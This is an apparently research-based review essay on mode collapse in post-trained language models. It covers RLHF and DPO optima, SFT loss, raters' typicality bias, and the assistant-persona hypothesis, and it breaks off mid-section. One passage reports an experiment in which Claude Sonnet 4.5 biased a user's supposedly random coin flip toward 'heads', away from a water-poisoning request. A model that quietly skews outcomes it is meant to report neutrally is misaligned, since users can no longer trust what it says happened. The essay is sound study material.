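log(π*(y₁)/π*(y₂)) = log(π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)) + (R(y₁) − R(y₂))/β

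If the model started with equal probabilities for two texts, only the reward term affects their relative probability after training, and the ratio grows exponentially with the gap between their rewards. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, a gap of 0.1 makes the higher-reward text about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other.

If two answers earn equal rewards, as two correct answers do in RLVR, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same at any β, so training never helps an unlikely good answer catch up with a likely one. This is a weaker reason to expect collapse, because it preserves uneven starting probabilities without making them more uneven. For example, ten equally likely stories with equal rewards would each stay at 10%.

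Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, a preprint from May 2024, concentrate on the starting point. They show that a lopsided reference model distorts the result even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. Suppose 70% of readers prefer story A to story B, but the SFT model writes A only 10% of the time and B 90% of the time. With β at 1, the optimal share for A is:

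(0.1 × 0.7) / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.3) ≈ 21%

Most readers prefer A, yet the model writes it about one time in five. If the reference model almost never writes A, RLHF leaves A's probability near zero, whatever readers prefer. Xiao and colleagues call this extreme case preference collapse.

They checked how unevenly real reference models distribute probability by sampling two responses to each prompt from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. One response was usually far more probable than the other, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that length is responsible, because every additional token lowers a text's probability. That makes the result hard to apply to plots. A particular 600-word story may be vastly less likely than a particular 300-word story, but there are also vastly more possible 600-word stories. Variety depends on the total probability of all the texts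 that tell a given kind of story, which comparing two individual texts doesn't measure.

### Whether the KL penalty is to blame

Researchers disagree about the role of the penalty. Slocum and colleagues name it as a cause of lost diversity, while *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes a proof that it prevents collapse, because every text that was possible before training keeps a probability above zero. The proof is correct but not very reassuring, because a probability above zero can still be tiny. Each of the nine losing stories in the last row of the table keeps a probability of about two in a billion.

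Without a penalty, the optimal model would write only the highest-scoring text. The penalty therefore works against collapse, but developers usually set it too low to have much effect. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the pressure toward collapse to the goal of maximizing average reward.

The same paper finds that, under idealized conditions, the log of the ratio between two outcomes' probabilities changes linearly during training. Suppose, for example, that each training step multiplies every story's probability by exp(0.1 × reward) and then rescales. After 200 steps without a penalty, the best of the ten stories has the same 86% share as in the optimum at β = 0.05. After 400 steps it has 99.7%. More training has the same effect as a lower β, and without a penalty the probability keeps concentrating as training continues.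 Researchers often call the resulting fall in the model's entropy "entropy collapse".

In practice, training can also narrow a model further than the formula requires. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to produce 1 or 2 at random, with the same reward for both. The optimum keeps the starting model's ratio of 1s to 2s. But across a range of penalties, all but one of the ordinary runs collapsed to a single answer. Most settled on 1, which the starting model already favored.

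Sampling probably explains this. An ordinary policy-gradient update reinforces an answer in proportion to how often the model produces it. While the model still makes formatting mistakes, both correct answers score above the average reward, but the more common one gains probability faster. The model then samples it even more often, which widens the gap. The same could happen with two equally good plots.

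### How DPO pushes rejected responses down

DPO has the same optimum as RLHF in theory, but it trains on fixed pairs. For a preferred response y_w and a rejected one y_l, define the margin m as:

m = β [log(π(y_w)/π(y_l)) − log(π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l))]

The loss is −log σ(m), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ). Differentiating it shows that each training step moves the model in the direction:

β σ(−m) [∇ log π(y_w) − ∇ log π(y_l)]

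The two gradients have equal weight and opposite signs, so the step pushes the probability of the preferred response up and that of the rejected one down. The push weakens as the margin between the two responses grows.

The loss depends only on the ratio between the two responses' probabilities, so it can fall while both responses become less likely. If the preferred response falls from 1% to 0.5% and the rejected one from 1% to 0.005%, the ratio rises a hundredfold. The lost probability goes to texts outside the pair, which raters never compared.

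A single choice shows where it tends to go. A language model gives each option a score, called a logit, then exponentiates and rescales the scores to get probabilities. A gradient step against one option lowers that option's logit and raises every other option's logit in proportion to its current probability. Say a model opens its stories in a lighthouse 60% of the time, in a market 30% and on a spaceship 10%, and training rejects the spaceship. One step of size 1 gives:

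| Opening | Before | Logit change | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighthouse | 60% | +0.6 | 71% |
| Market | 30% | +0.3 | 26% |
| Spaceship | 10% | −0.9 | 3% |

The market also becomes less likely, although nothing in the data counted against it. In real DPO, the preferred response also becomes more likely and all texts share the same weights, so the outcome is less predictable. But rejecting unusual responses can strengthen a model's favorite even when that favorite appears in no preference pair.

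### Setting variety separately

Slocum and colleagues, whose paper appeared at ICLR in 2025, proposed a change to the objective. The KL penalty combines two terms. One is the entropy of the trained model, H(π), which rewards variety. The other is a cross-entropy, H(π, π_ref), which charges the model for writing text that the reference model finds unlikely. Standard RLHF gives both the same weight, β. Slocum and colleagues give the entropy term its own weight, α:

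maximize: average reward + α H(π) − β H(π, π_ref)

The optimal model becomes:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) × exp(R(y)/α)

They illustrate the difference with an example in which 80% of people prefer one response and 20% the other. If the reference model is neutral, standard RLHF at β = 0.1 raises the 4-to-1 preference to the tenth power, so the model produces the majority's choice 99.9999% of the time. With α at 1, it would produce the two responses 80% and 20% of the time. The reward's effect is still exponential, but dividing the reward by a larger number makes the effect milder.

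The new optimum is DPO's optimum with the probability of each whole text raised to the power β/α and then rescaled. If α is twice β, a text that was 100 times as likely as another becomes 10 times as likely. This resembles sampling at a higher temperature, but ordinary temperature flattens each choice of token separately, so a long text has hundreds of chances to go wrong. Flattening the probabilities of whole texts keeps them in the same order, so nonsense remains less likely than sensible prose.

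Slocum and colleagues tested a DPO-style version, Soft Preference Learning, on Mistral-7B-Instruct, using Anthropic's public preference data. They sampled 16 responses to each of 500 prompts and paired each of three diversity measures with each of three quality measures. Their method gave a better trade-off than DPO with ordinary temperature sampling on all nine pairs, and it also beat DPO with more careful sampling methods on six. Quality still fell as α rose, though the text never became mostly nonsense.

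They also asked for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close family member. Both printed DPO stories are about a Dr. Amelia and her sick or elderly father. At a temperature of 1.4, one DPO story breaks down into fragments of code. With α at twice β, the doctors are Alanna and Emma Hughes, and the relatives are a mother and a sister, but both stories are about a doctor with a gravely ill relative. The names and family ties clearly vary more, but these two examples give little sign that the plots do.

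Sharpening is useful for some purposes. Standard DPO did best on easy and medium mathematics problems, and the new method helped mainly on hard problems with many attempts. Slocum and colleagues also note that raters disagree on 37% of the pairs in the Anthropic data, probably often by mistake, and that favoring the majority filters out some of this noise. A 55% to 45% preference between two stories might be such noise, or it might mean that nearly half of readers really prefer the second story.

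### SFT without a reward

SFT has no reward model and usually no KL penalty, so the formula doesn't apply to it, but it can still concentrate probability. *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) traces the problem to SFT's standard loss, cross-entropy. If a training example is "I like coffee", each step raises the logit of "coffee" and lowers those of all the alternatives, including "tea", in proportion to their probability. The loss on that example keeps falling until "coffee" has a probability of 1.

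With enough examples this wouldn't matter. If half of them used "tea" and half used the other word, the best model would give each word a 50% probability. But SFT data often has only one response per prompt, and developers may train on it several times. The model can then learn that particular response instead of the range of possible ones.

Li, Chen and colleagues developed an alternative called GEM. In its simplest form, it takes probability only from the model's top choice, and stops once the training example's token has become the top choice. The version they tested is a smoother one. They trained the Llama 3.1 8B base model for three passes through a public set of responses written by other language models:

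| Training method | Output entropy |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.42 |
| Cross-entropy with weight decay | 0.41 |
| Cross-entropy with noise added to the inputs | 0.43 |
| GEM | 0.76 |

Single responses from models trained with GEM were about as good as those from models trained with cross-entropy. The win rate against GPT-4 in chat was 24.9% for GEM and 24.5% for cross-entropy, and scores on code were almost identical. With up to 100 attempts per coding problem, GEM solved 82.5% and cross-entropy 75.5%. So, at least for chat and code, a model can keep much of the entropy that ordinary SFT removes without giving worse answers.

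Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, prove that GEM is equivalent to ordinary cross-entropy with a temperature built into the training. If training ran to completion, the GEM model would match an ordinary SFT model sampled at a higher temperature, about 1.4 for the setting that Li, Chen and colleagues used. SFT stops well before that point, so the two methods produce different models, but some of GEM's extra entropy may just come from the temperature built into its training.

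Klypa and Cherednichenko argue that SFT narrows a model's range because it neglects rare patterns in its own data and erodes what the model learned in pretraining. They report this narrowing in tests of several model families, which included story continuations. They also report that a loss function they designed, which gives extra weight to tokens the model underpredicts, increased diversity without hurting quality.

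### Testing the account

If optimization concentrates probability, narrowing should depend on reward gaps, β and the length of training. The evidence on reward gaps fits fairly well. The accidental reward for positive sentiment, which made every story end at a wedding, created large gaps between stories. The last stage of Olmo 3's training had no KL penalty, but it mostly rewarded correct answers, which created few gaps between stories. Story diversity hardly changed during that stage. Training length also matters in mathematics, where extra passes over solved problems reduced the range of solutions.

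The prediction about β has been less accurate, since a higher KL penalty made the summaries in Kirk and colleagues' experiments less varied. The formula describes the result of perfect training, which their runs evidently didn't reach. β alone is therefore an unreliable predictor of a real model's diversity.

Real losses can also be far smaller than the formula suggests. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, already a chat model, with a reward model and tested it on creative questions. Two standard reinforcement learning methods lowered its embedding diversity from 0.220 to about 0.19, but the average number of meaningfully different answers barely changed, falling from 4.01 to 3.96 with one method and 3.88 with the other. When the researchers adjusted the rewards so that all high-scoring answers would be equally likely at the optimum, this number rose to 4.14 or 4.62, depending on the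 form of the KL penalty, while embedding diversity stayed no higher than with the standard methods.

The account also doesn't explain which stories become most likely. In the example with ten stories, the effective number falls to 2 whether the favored story is about a lighthouse keeper or a murderer. The formula takes the rewards as given, so any general preference for typical writing would have to be part of the reward. And the account can't explain the drop at SFT, which was the largest for Olmo 3's stories. The possible explanations for that drop are overfitting and training responses that were already too similar.

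The formula applies to whole texts, and its effect on plots depends on which features of a text affect the reward. Suppose the ten stories are ten plots, each with a million equally likely wordings, and the reward depends only on the plot. At β = 0.05, the effective number of plots again falls to about 2, but the wordings of each plot stay equally likely because they have the same reward. The total entropy therefore falls by only 10%, from 16.1 to 14.5 nats. The result resembles Olmo 3's stories, which vary in wording but have similar content.

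## Explanation two: raters prefer the typical

Zhang and colleagues propose that raters favor familiar, predictable text, even when a less conventional text is just as good. A reward model learns this typicality bias from their ratings, and training then amplifies it by optimizing the language model for high reward. Collecting more ratings or building a perfect reward model wouldn't help, because the bias is in the ratings.

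Zhang and colleagues presented this work at ICML in 2026. The evidence for typicality bias as a cause of mode collapse is limited, especially for fiction, but some researchers already treat the idea as established. Mozo Quesada and colleagues, for instance, describe the bias as a root cause.

### How a small bias sharpens a model

Zhang and colleagues write the reward for a response y to a prompt x as:

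r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

Here r_true is the response's true quality, and π_ref is its probability under a base model. This probability stands in for typicality because a base model has learned what text is usually like. The weight α is how much raters reward typicality, and the noise term ε depends only on the prompt.

Under RLHF, the optimal model multiplies each text's old probability by exp(reward/β). The typicality part of the reward contributes exp(α log π_ref/β), which is just π_ref raised to the power α/β. The noise is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels. That leaves:

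π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(x, y)/β)

If several stories are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them, so only the power changes their relative probabilities. For example, the reference model might write two such stories 60% and 40% of the time, a ratio of 1.5. With α at 0.57 and β at 0.1, the exponent is 6.7. The ratio becomes 1.5^6.7, or about 15, and the shares become about 94% and 6%. With β at 1, the exponent is 1.57 and the shares are about 65% and 35%.

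The bias therefore does serious damage only when the KL penalty is weak, so it adds to the optimization account more than it competes with it. It also explains how training could favor one of two equally good stories, which the optimization account doesn't. Equal rewards would leave the ratio of the two stories' probabilities unchanged, but if raters have a typicality bias, the more typical story gets a higher reward.

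### The evidence from ratings

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a public dataset from Nvidia in which people rated responses for correctness and overall helpfulness. They found 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with the same correctness rating. For each response they computed the average log-probability per token under two base models, then tested how well the difference within a pair predicted which response people had rated more helpful. They estimated α at 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each plus or minus 0.07.

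The effect is fairly large. When the difference in predictability went from one standard deviation below average to one above, a response's chance of winning rose by 17 to 19 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues also ran the test on all 28,283 pairs, controlling for correctness, and got an α of 0.46 to 0.49.

In an appendix, they took 2,500 preference pairs from each of four datasets and counted how often a base model gave the preferred response the higher probability. These are the ranges across five base models:

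| Dataset | Source of the judgments | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Reddit summaries | people | 51.6–56.4% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 57.5–60.2% |
| HelpSteer2 | people | 56.2–60.8% |
| Skywork Preference | mixed | 58.8–61.7% |

This is weaker evidence than the HelpSteer test because it doesn't control for quality. A base model should usually assign a higher probability to a sensible answer than to a confused one, so some agreement would appear even if raters had no bias. Zhang and colleagues report agreement 4 to 12 points above chance, but the lowest value is 1.6 points above chance, which is within sampling error.

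Agreement is also lowest for Reddit summaries, where Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF removed most of the within-prompt diversity. This suggests that a model can lose most of its diversity even when raters don't strongly prefer typical text. It doesn't rule out typicality bias, because a low β can amplify even a slight preference.

Zhang and colleagues also cite several findings from psychology. People tend to like things more after repeated exposure, give more weight to what they can easily recall, and accept information less critically when it fits what they already believe. They also tend to judge text as truer and better when it is easy to process, which is probably the finding most relevant to someone comparing two stories in a hurry. But one of the cited studies, by Meyers-Levy and Tybout, is best known for finding that people rated mildly unusual products above completely typical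 ones, so this research doesn't mean that people like the most predictable story best.

### Per-token averages and whole stories

Zhang and colleagues fitted α to the average log-probability per token, but the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. For a 200-token story, the average is the total divided by 200, so the weight on the total should be about 0.003 instead of 0.57. With β at 0.1, the exponent is then 1.03, and the 60% story rises to only 60.3%. The jump to 94% shows how the formula works, but the HelpSteer estimate doesn't support it as a prediction.

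The bias could still matter if some kinds of story have more predictable prose than others. Suppose a model writes two kinds equally often, and one is more predictable by 0.4 nats per token. (The standard deviation of such differences in the matched HelpSteer pairs is about 0.6.) With α at 0.57, the reward gap is 0.23, so people would choose the more predictable kind 56% of the time. At β = 0.1, that kind would rise from 50% to 91% of the optimal model's stories.

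This version of the bias predicts that training favors the stories with the smoothest prose, which may not be the ones the model wrote most often beforehand. The original formula predicts that the model collapses onto the stories it already wrote most often.

### Predictable text may just be better

Two responses can be equally correct while one is clearer or closer to what the user asked for. Raters would have good reason to prefer that response, and a base model may also assign it a higher probability. Some of the measured α could therefore reflect quality that the correctness ratings missed. Matching on correctness controls for even less of the difference in quality between stories, since a dull story and a brilliant one can be equally free of errors. HelpSteer also isn't a fiction dataset, so the α measured on it may not apply to stories.

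Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, found it hard to separate quality from predictability in fiction. They wanted pairs of stories by the finished Zephyr model that were equally good but not equally predictable. Asking the model for an improbable story didn't make its stories less predictable. Raising the temperature did, and so did selecting the less predictable of its ordinary stories, but both methods produced some broken stories. In one, a map shows a river that, according to the next line, hasn't existed for centuries.

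The two researchers read eight pairs without knowing which story was which, and preferred the more predictable story in six. Three of the eight less predictable stories scored 2 or lower out of 5 for coherence, compared with one of the more predictable stories. Eight pairs are too few for firm conclusions, but a rater who prefers predictable stories like these may be choosing the ones that make sense.

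A larger study suggests that this problem is specific to text written by language models. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) had 26 professional writers make 8,618 judgments of short expressions, mostly from New Yorker fiction and passages by OLMo models. The researchers measured how unusual each expression was compared with the models' training data. More unusual expressions were less likely to fit their context in the OLMo passages, but not in the human fiction. Preference data consists mostly of model responses, where unusual writing is more likely to be a mistake.

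The writers showed no general preference for typical phrasing. The odds that they judged an expression creative nearly doubled with each standard deviation increase in unusualness. But they still judged the most unusual quarter of expressions not creative about 91% of the time, so rewarding rarity alone would be a poor remedy.

### Ordinary readers and expert writers

Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, compared the preferences of expert and ordinary readers. They asked 28 writers, nearly all from graduate creative writing programs, and three AI models to write short passages in the style of well-known authors. In blind comparisons that excluded their own work, the writers preferred the human passage in 82.7% of pairs. The 131 ordinary readers preferred it in 44.0%, which is not clearly different from an even split.

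Ordinary readers often explained their choices by saying that a passage "flows well" or was "easier to follow". One complained about the unbearably long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is known for them. These comments are consistent with people liking text that is easy to process. Ordinary readers are also probably more like the people who rate responses for AI companies than novelists are. But Chakrabarty and Dhillon didn't measure how predictable the passages were, and the ordinary readers agreed with one another only slightly better than chance, so they can't have shared a strong preference.

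Experts can also be swayed by readability. After the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on individual authors' books, the experts preferred its passages to the human ones in 62% of pairs. One expert later learned that AI had written some of the passages they chose, and worried that they had picked the easier writing over something more unusual.

*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* did measure predictability, using perplexity, which is how surprising a text is to a language model. Its 115 participants rated 100 human and 100 AI stories, and their ratings fell slightly as perplexity rose. The strongest correlation, −0.23 for how effective a story was, accounts for only about 5% of the variation in those ratings. The correlations were negligible among the AI stories alone, which are the better comparison for preference data. West and Potts also found almost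 no relationship between how original a poem was and how much readers liked it. Ordinary readers may have a slight bias towards typical writing, but the evidence from fiction and poetry so far is weak.

### AI judges

Much of the preference data for recent models comes from AI judges, so their preferences may matter more than people's. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) reports that nearly all the models it tested favored responses with lower perplexity, several of them more strongly than people did. Later work on subjects other than fiction found that perplexity explains only part of AI judges' preferences. In *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), the correlation between a judge's preference and the difference in log-perplexity was only about −0.3 to −0.4. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that judges still favored their own answers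 to coding problems when all the answers compared had low perplexity.

*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* used Llama 3.3 70B to judge fiction. The judge clearly scored AI stories higher than human ones and gave every AI story full marks for creativity. Across all the stories, its scores fell as perplexity rose on all 11 qualities tested, including originality and surprise. Among the AI stories alone, the relationship was very weak and ran in the opposite direction, though the full marks left little variation to measure. So although the overall pattern resembles a strong typicality bias, there is little sign that the judge would choose the more predictable of two AI stories, which is what typicality bias in preference data requires.

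Nik Khah and Bahreini tested whether post-training makes judges prefer predictable stories. They had each OLMo 2 and Zephyr checkpoint choose the better story in 200 pairs written by the other family. No post-trained checkpoint's preference for the more predictable story exceeded its base model's by even one percentage point. With only ten story prompts, they couldn't rule out an increase of about 5 points on the pairs that differed most. The models they tested have 7 billion parameters, and developers generally use much larger judges.

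### What should happen at each stage

Typicality bias can't directly explain the variety lost during SFT, which accounted for most of the loss in Tülu 3's poems and Olmo 3's stories. The bias could still contribute indirectly if the example responses came from models that had already been through preference training, or if people had selected them. Zhang and colleagues don't claim it is the only cause, and they also mention overfitting during SFT and rigid chat templates. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that SFT can leave a model either less or more varied than its target, depending on the model and the dataset.

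At the preference stage, the hypothesis makes a prediction that researchers can check. If training rewards typical text, the stories should become more predictable to a base model. Nik Khah and Bahreini had each checkpoint write 20 stories for each of ten prompts, and measured how surprising the stories were to the other family's base model. These are the changes in average surprise per token:

| | SFT, compared with base | DPO, compared with base |
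|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | −9.2% | −7.0% |
| Zephyr | −24.9% | −24.0% |

The stories became more predictable at SFT, before any preference training, and DPO did not make them more predictable. Yet *Mind the Gap* found that stories from OLMo 2 7B lost variety at DPO. The stories apparently became more like one another without becoming more typical of text in general. This is the best evidence against typicality bias as the main cause of the loss of variety at DPO.

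This doesn't settle the question for human raters, because language models judged the preference data for both families. The stories did become more familiar in one sense, since OLMo 2's final checkpoint predicted the DPO stories much better than the SFT stories, relative to its own base model. DPO may therefore have moved the model towards a house style that is favored in its developers' data but isn't especially typical as measured by other base models.

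### Names that base models rarely use

Stock names are another problem for the hypothesis. Mara is more common than Elara in the fiction in Olmo 3's pretraining data, and raising the base model's probabilities to any power above 1 would increase that lead. Yet Olmo 3 Think strongly favors Elara.

A defender could reply that the reference model in RLHF or DPO is normally the SFT model, which may already favor Elara. That is a fair point, but it changes the formula. If the KL penalty refers to the SFT model while raters' sense of what is typical comes from ordinary text, the optimal model becomes:

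π*(y | x) ∝ π_SFT(y | x) × π_base(y | x)^(α/β) × exp(r_true(x, y)/β)

The bias now works slightly against Elara, because the base model assigns the name a low probability. Any preference for Elara must come from SFT or from some other part of the reward. Typicality bias would favor Elara only if raters preferred text that the SFT model assigns a high probability. People who read a lot of chatbot prose might have this preference, and so might AI judges trained on it. But Zhang and colleagues estimated α with base models, so their test provides no evidence of it.

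A name is also only a few tokens in a story of several hundred, so changing it hardly affects the per-token average in the HelpSteer test. If raters do reward predictable prose, their preference could help explain smooth sentences and conventional plots, but it is unlikely to explain why so many characters have the same name.

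## Explanation three: the assistant persona

Pretraining exposes a model to text by millions of people, and a base model can continue a document in the style of many of them. Post-training then teaches the model to answer as one character, a helpful and knowledgeable assistant. According to the third explanation, this character becomes the default author of everything the model writes, including ghost stories.

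Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), three researchers at Anthropic, set out the underlying idea in detail in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that a model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that post-training selects and refines one of them. They don't claim the idea as their own and credit several earlier writers, including janus. They discuss how assistants behave in general but not how varied an assistant's stories are, so the link between persona and creative range needs explaining.

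### One author instead of many

Suppose a model's response y to a prompt x depends on which author a it is imitating:

p(y | x) = Σₐ p(a | x) × p(y | a, x)

The first factor is the probability of each author given the prompt, and the second is the probability that this author would write y. Say a base model divides its probability evenly among 20 authors, each with five equally likely plots that nobody else uses, which makes 100 stories. If post-training gives one author 90% of the probability and splits the rest evenly among the other 19, the effective number of stories (the exponential of the entropy) drops to about 9, even though every author still has five plots.

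If the persona hypothesis is right, a prompt that makes the model likely to write as other authors again should restore the variety. Reward optimization and typicality bias give no particular reason to expect this, because both concern how training reweights texts, whoever seems to be writing them. The persona hypothesis also predicts that stories written for unrelated prompts will grow more alike, since they now share an author. This fits the finding that Olmo's continuations of magazine, workshop and hobbyist fiction converged on one style.

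Similar stories could still come from a single persona, even though a human author asked for twenty stories would write twenty different ones. Researchers usually sample each story separately, so each one is the persona's first answer to the request. A person with no memory of earlier requests might also keep starting with the same idea.

### Removing the chat template

The easiest way to move a model out of the assistant's role is to leave out the chat template. Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, gave five post-trained models the same instructions with and without it. For the story tasks, they took 512 prompts from each of three datasets, sampled ten responses per prompt at temperature 1, and measured the average embedding distance between them. These are the results for WritingPrompts and for ROCStories, a collection of five-sentence everyday stories:

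| Model | WritingPrompts, with template | WritingPrompts, without | ROCStories, with template | ROCStories, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| Tülu 3 8B after SFT | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.37 |

Removing the template raised the distance by 18% to 37% on WritingPrompts and by 42% to 122% on ROCStories. The third story dataset gave similar results. Across all nine tasks, which also included factual questions and travel recommendations, the output was more varied without the template in 41 of 45 comparisons.

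The Tülu checkpoint has been through SFT but no preference optimization, so the template can reduce variety after SFT alone. With its template, this checkpoint was more varied on WritingPrompts than any of the other four models were without theirs. But the models come from different developers, so we can't use this comparison to isolate the effect of preference optimization.

Yun and colleagues also tried two formats in between. One kept the template's layout but replaced its markers with meaningless ones. The other dropped the markers and kept only plain labels for the user and the assistant. Both restored some variety, but much less than the bare instruction did. Apparently, text that merely looks like a conversation with an assistant is enough to narrow the model's responses, even without the exact markers it was trained on.

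Asking a small Llama model to be creative inside the template recovered only 9% of the difference between the two formats on WritingPrompts and 16% on ROCStories. Raising the temperature also added less variety with the template than without it. The persona hypothesis would explain why the request helped so little, because a model asked to be creative would still be writing as the assistant.

### What the bare prompt brings back

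Without a chat template, a model may also stop doing what the prompt asks. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the text "Please write me a poem about cats" with no chat formatting. Instead of writing a poem, it treated the sentence as part of a programming notebook and continued with the file's metadata. A base model might do the same, which supports the idea that the assistant is only one of the things the model can simulate.

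Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, saw the same thing on a larger scale. They gave 16 post-trained models short openings such as "Actually," without a template, and collected 256,000 responses. The responses ranged from law to cooking to fiction. With the template, the models often just asked the user what they meant. But the text without it sometimes degenerated into endless repetition, in 1.9% of responses from DeepSeek models and 10.3% from Qwen models. The models also kept strong preferences of their own. More than half of the output from OpenAI's GPT-OSS models was about programming or mathematics. (There were no base models in the study, so these preferences may date from pretraining.)

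How much of the recovered variety in the template experiment is useful, then? An extra experiment by Yun and colleagues helps to answer this. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on Tülu 3's SFT data, once with the usual template and once with plain instructions. The last column is the score on IFEval, a test of following exact instructions:

| Training and prompting | WritingPrompts | ROCStories | Story Cloze | IFEval |
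|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template in both | 0.425 | 0.365 | 0.377 | 30.9% |
| Template in training only | 0.551 | 0.474 | 0.456 | 16.5% |
| No template in either | 0.526 | 0.398 | 0.391 | 31.4% |

The model in the middle row writes the most varied stories, but it scores slightly below the base model's 18.0% on IFEval, so some of that variety probably comes from ignoring the prompt. The last row is more informative because that model follows instructions as well as the first. It kept 80% of the gain in diversity on WritingPrompts, which is good evidence that the template itself makes longer stories more alike. It kept only 31% and 18% on the two sets of short stories, where most of the gain seems to have come from prompting a model in a format it hadn't been trained on.

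Yun and colleagues describe the last two rows as roughly equal, which is fair for WritingPrompts but not for the short stories. They also trained only one model of each kind, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

The last row is slightly puzzling under the persona hypothesis, because both models learned from the same assistant responses and so should have learned the same persona. Perhaps a plain instruction leaves more doubt about who is writing, since plain instructions also appear all over the web, while the template appears almost only before the assistant's answers.

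### The template and the weights

None of these tests measures the diversity of a base model's stories, so they can't show how much variety is still missing once the template is removed. *Mind the Gap* makes that comparison, and its finished models were still less diverse than their base models with the same plain prompt, so part of the loss is in the weights. The researchers also gave the five finished models a chat version of the prompt, which added the template and replaced "The story is as follows" with the instruction "Write a story".

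The chat version lowered diversity further on every measure except n-gram diversity in Llama 3.1 8B. The chat stories also scored lower on quality, measured by how closely they resembled human stories, so it's less likely that the plain prompt's extra variety came from bad writing. The wording changed along with the template, so the second drop isn't due to the template alone. Without printed values, it's hard to say which of the two effects is larger.

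Some of the narrowing that remains without the template may also come from the persona rather than from sharpening, because the persona can influence text that the assistant isn't supposed to be writing. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was about to flip a coin, with heads meaning a dice problem and tails meaning a script for poisoning a city's water supply. The model completed the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Over 50 versions of the test, its base model usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability. If the assistant's preferences can affect a coin flip in someone else's message, its taste in plots could presumably affect a story written without a template.

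This protects the hypothesis from one objection but makes it harder to test, because a lack of variety without the template can now be explained as the persona leaking, while a return of variety still counts as support. The template results also have a simpler explanation. SFT and preference optimization train on templated prompts, so their effects should be strongest on such prompts and weaker on unfamiliar ones, with or without a persona. A better test would keep the template and ask the model to write as a different author.

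### Asking for another author

*Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (Hamilton, 2024) was an early attempt at this. Hamilton wrote 1,458 prompts that varied the author's education, ethnicity, gender and sexual orientation, as well as the audience and the type of story. Three OpenAI models each wrote one story per prompt, and Hamilton used a clustering program to look for recurring topics.

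The program found no coherent topic in most of the stories from the two older models, davinci-instruct-beta and text-davinci-003. It found many topics in the stories from gpt-3.5-turbo, the chat model, including one about a village, a tree and a man called Kofi. Characters named Amara, Rachel and Mary kept appearing no matter which author the prompt described. Hamilton concluded that the model was close to losing the ability to write as anyone else.

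The older models included one that OpenAI had trained with RLHF, so the sharpest change came with the chat model. That fits the persona hypothesis, but Gwern had found text-davinci-003's poetry very narrow, and the models may differ in other ways. Hamilton tested no base model and reports the main result only as a chart. A clustering program will also find clearer topics in stories that are simply better focused.

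*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) examines the same ability under controlled conditions, using questions about values instead of stories. Each question describes an everyday decision with two reasonable answers, such as an individualist one and a collectivist one. The researchers trained models to favor one side. Throughout training, they asked questions neutrally to see the model's default, and also explicitly told the model to answer from a given side. They call success at the second task steerability.

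The models' default moved to the trained side almost immediately. With more training, they also stopped following instructions to take the other side. Both effects appeared with SFT, DPO and RLHF, and grew with longer training or a weaker KL penalty. Dierking and colleagues therefore attribute them to how strongly the training pushed the models in a single direction, rather than to any one stage.

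In its simplest form, the persona hypothesis says that the model can still write as other authors and only needs to be asked. These results suggest that enough one-sided training makes those authors harder to elicit. When steering failed, the models usually couldn't identify which answer matched the requested view. A little extra training on recognizing the matching answer raised steerability from near zero to over 90% on new questions, while the models' default answers mostly stayed the same. The ability was evidently easy to recover, but the recognition prompts closely resembled the steering prompts, so the improvement may partly reflect familiarity with the prompt format.

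The training was much more one-sided than any real recipe, and most of the tests were multiple choice. Steerability lasted longer when the models wrote their own answers. Some checkpoints that no longer picked the opposing answer could still argue for it. Steerability might last even longer in fiction, but it might not, because an author's voice is harder to specify than a position on individualism.

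### The assistant inside the model

If a model has an assistant persona, it should be detectable in the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for it in versions of Gemma, Qwen and Llama. They had each model answer the same questions in up to 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged the activations for each role. They defined the assistant axis as the direction from the average of these roles to the model's default activations.

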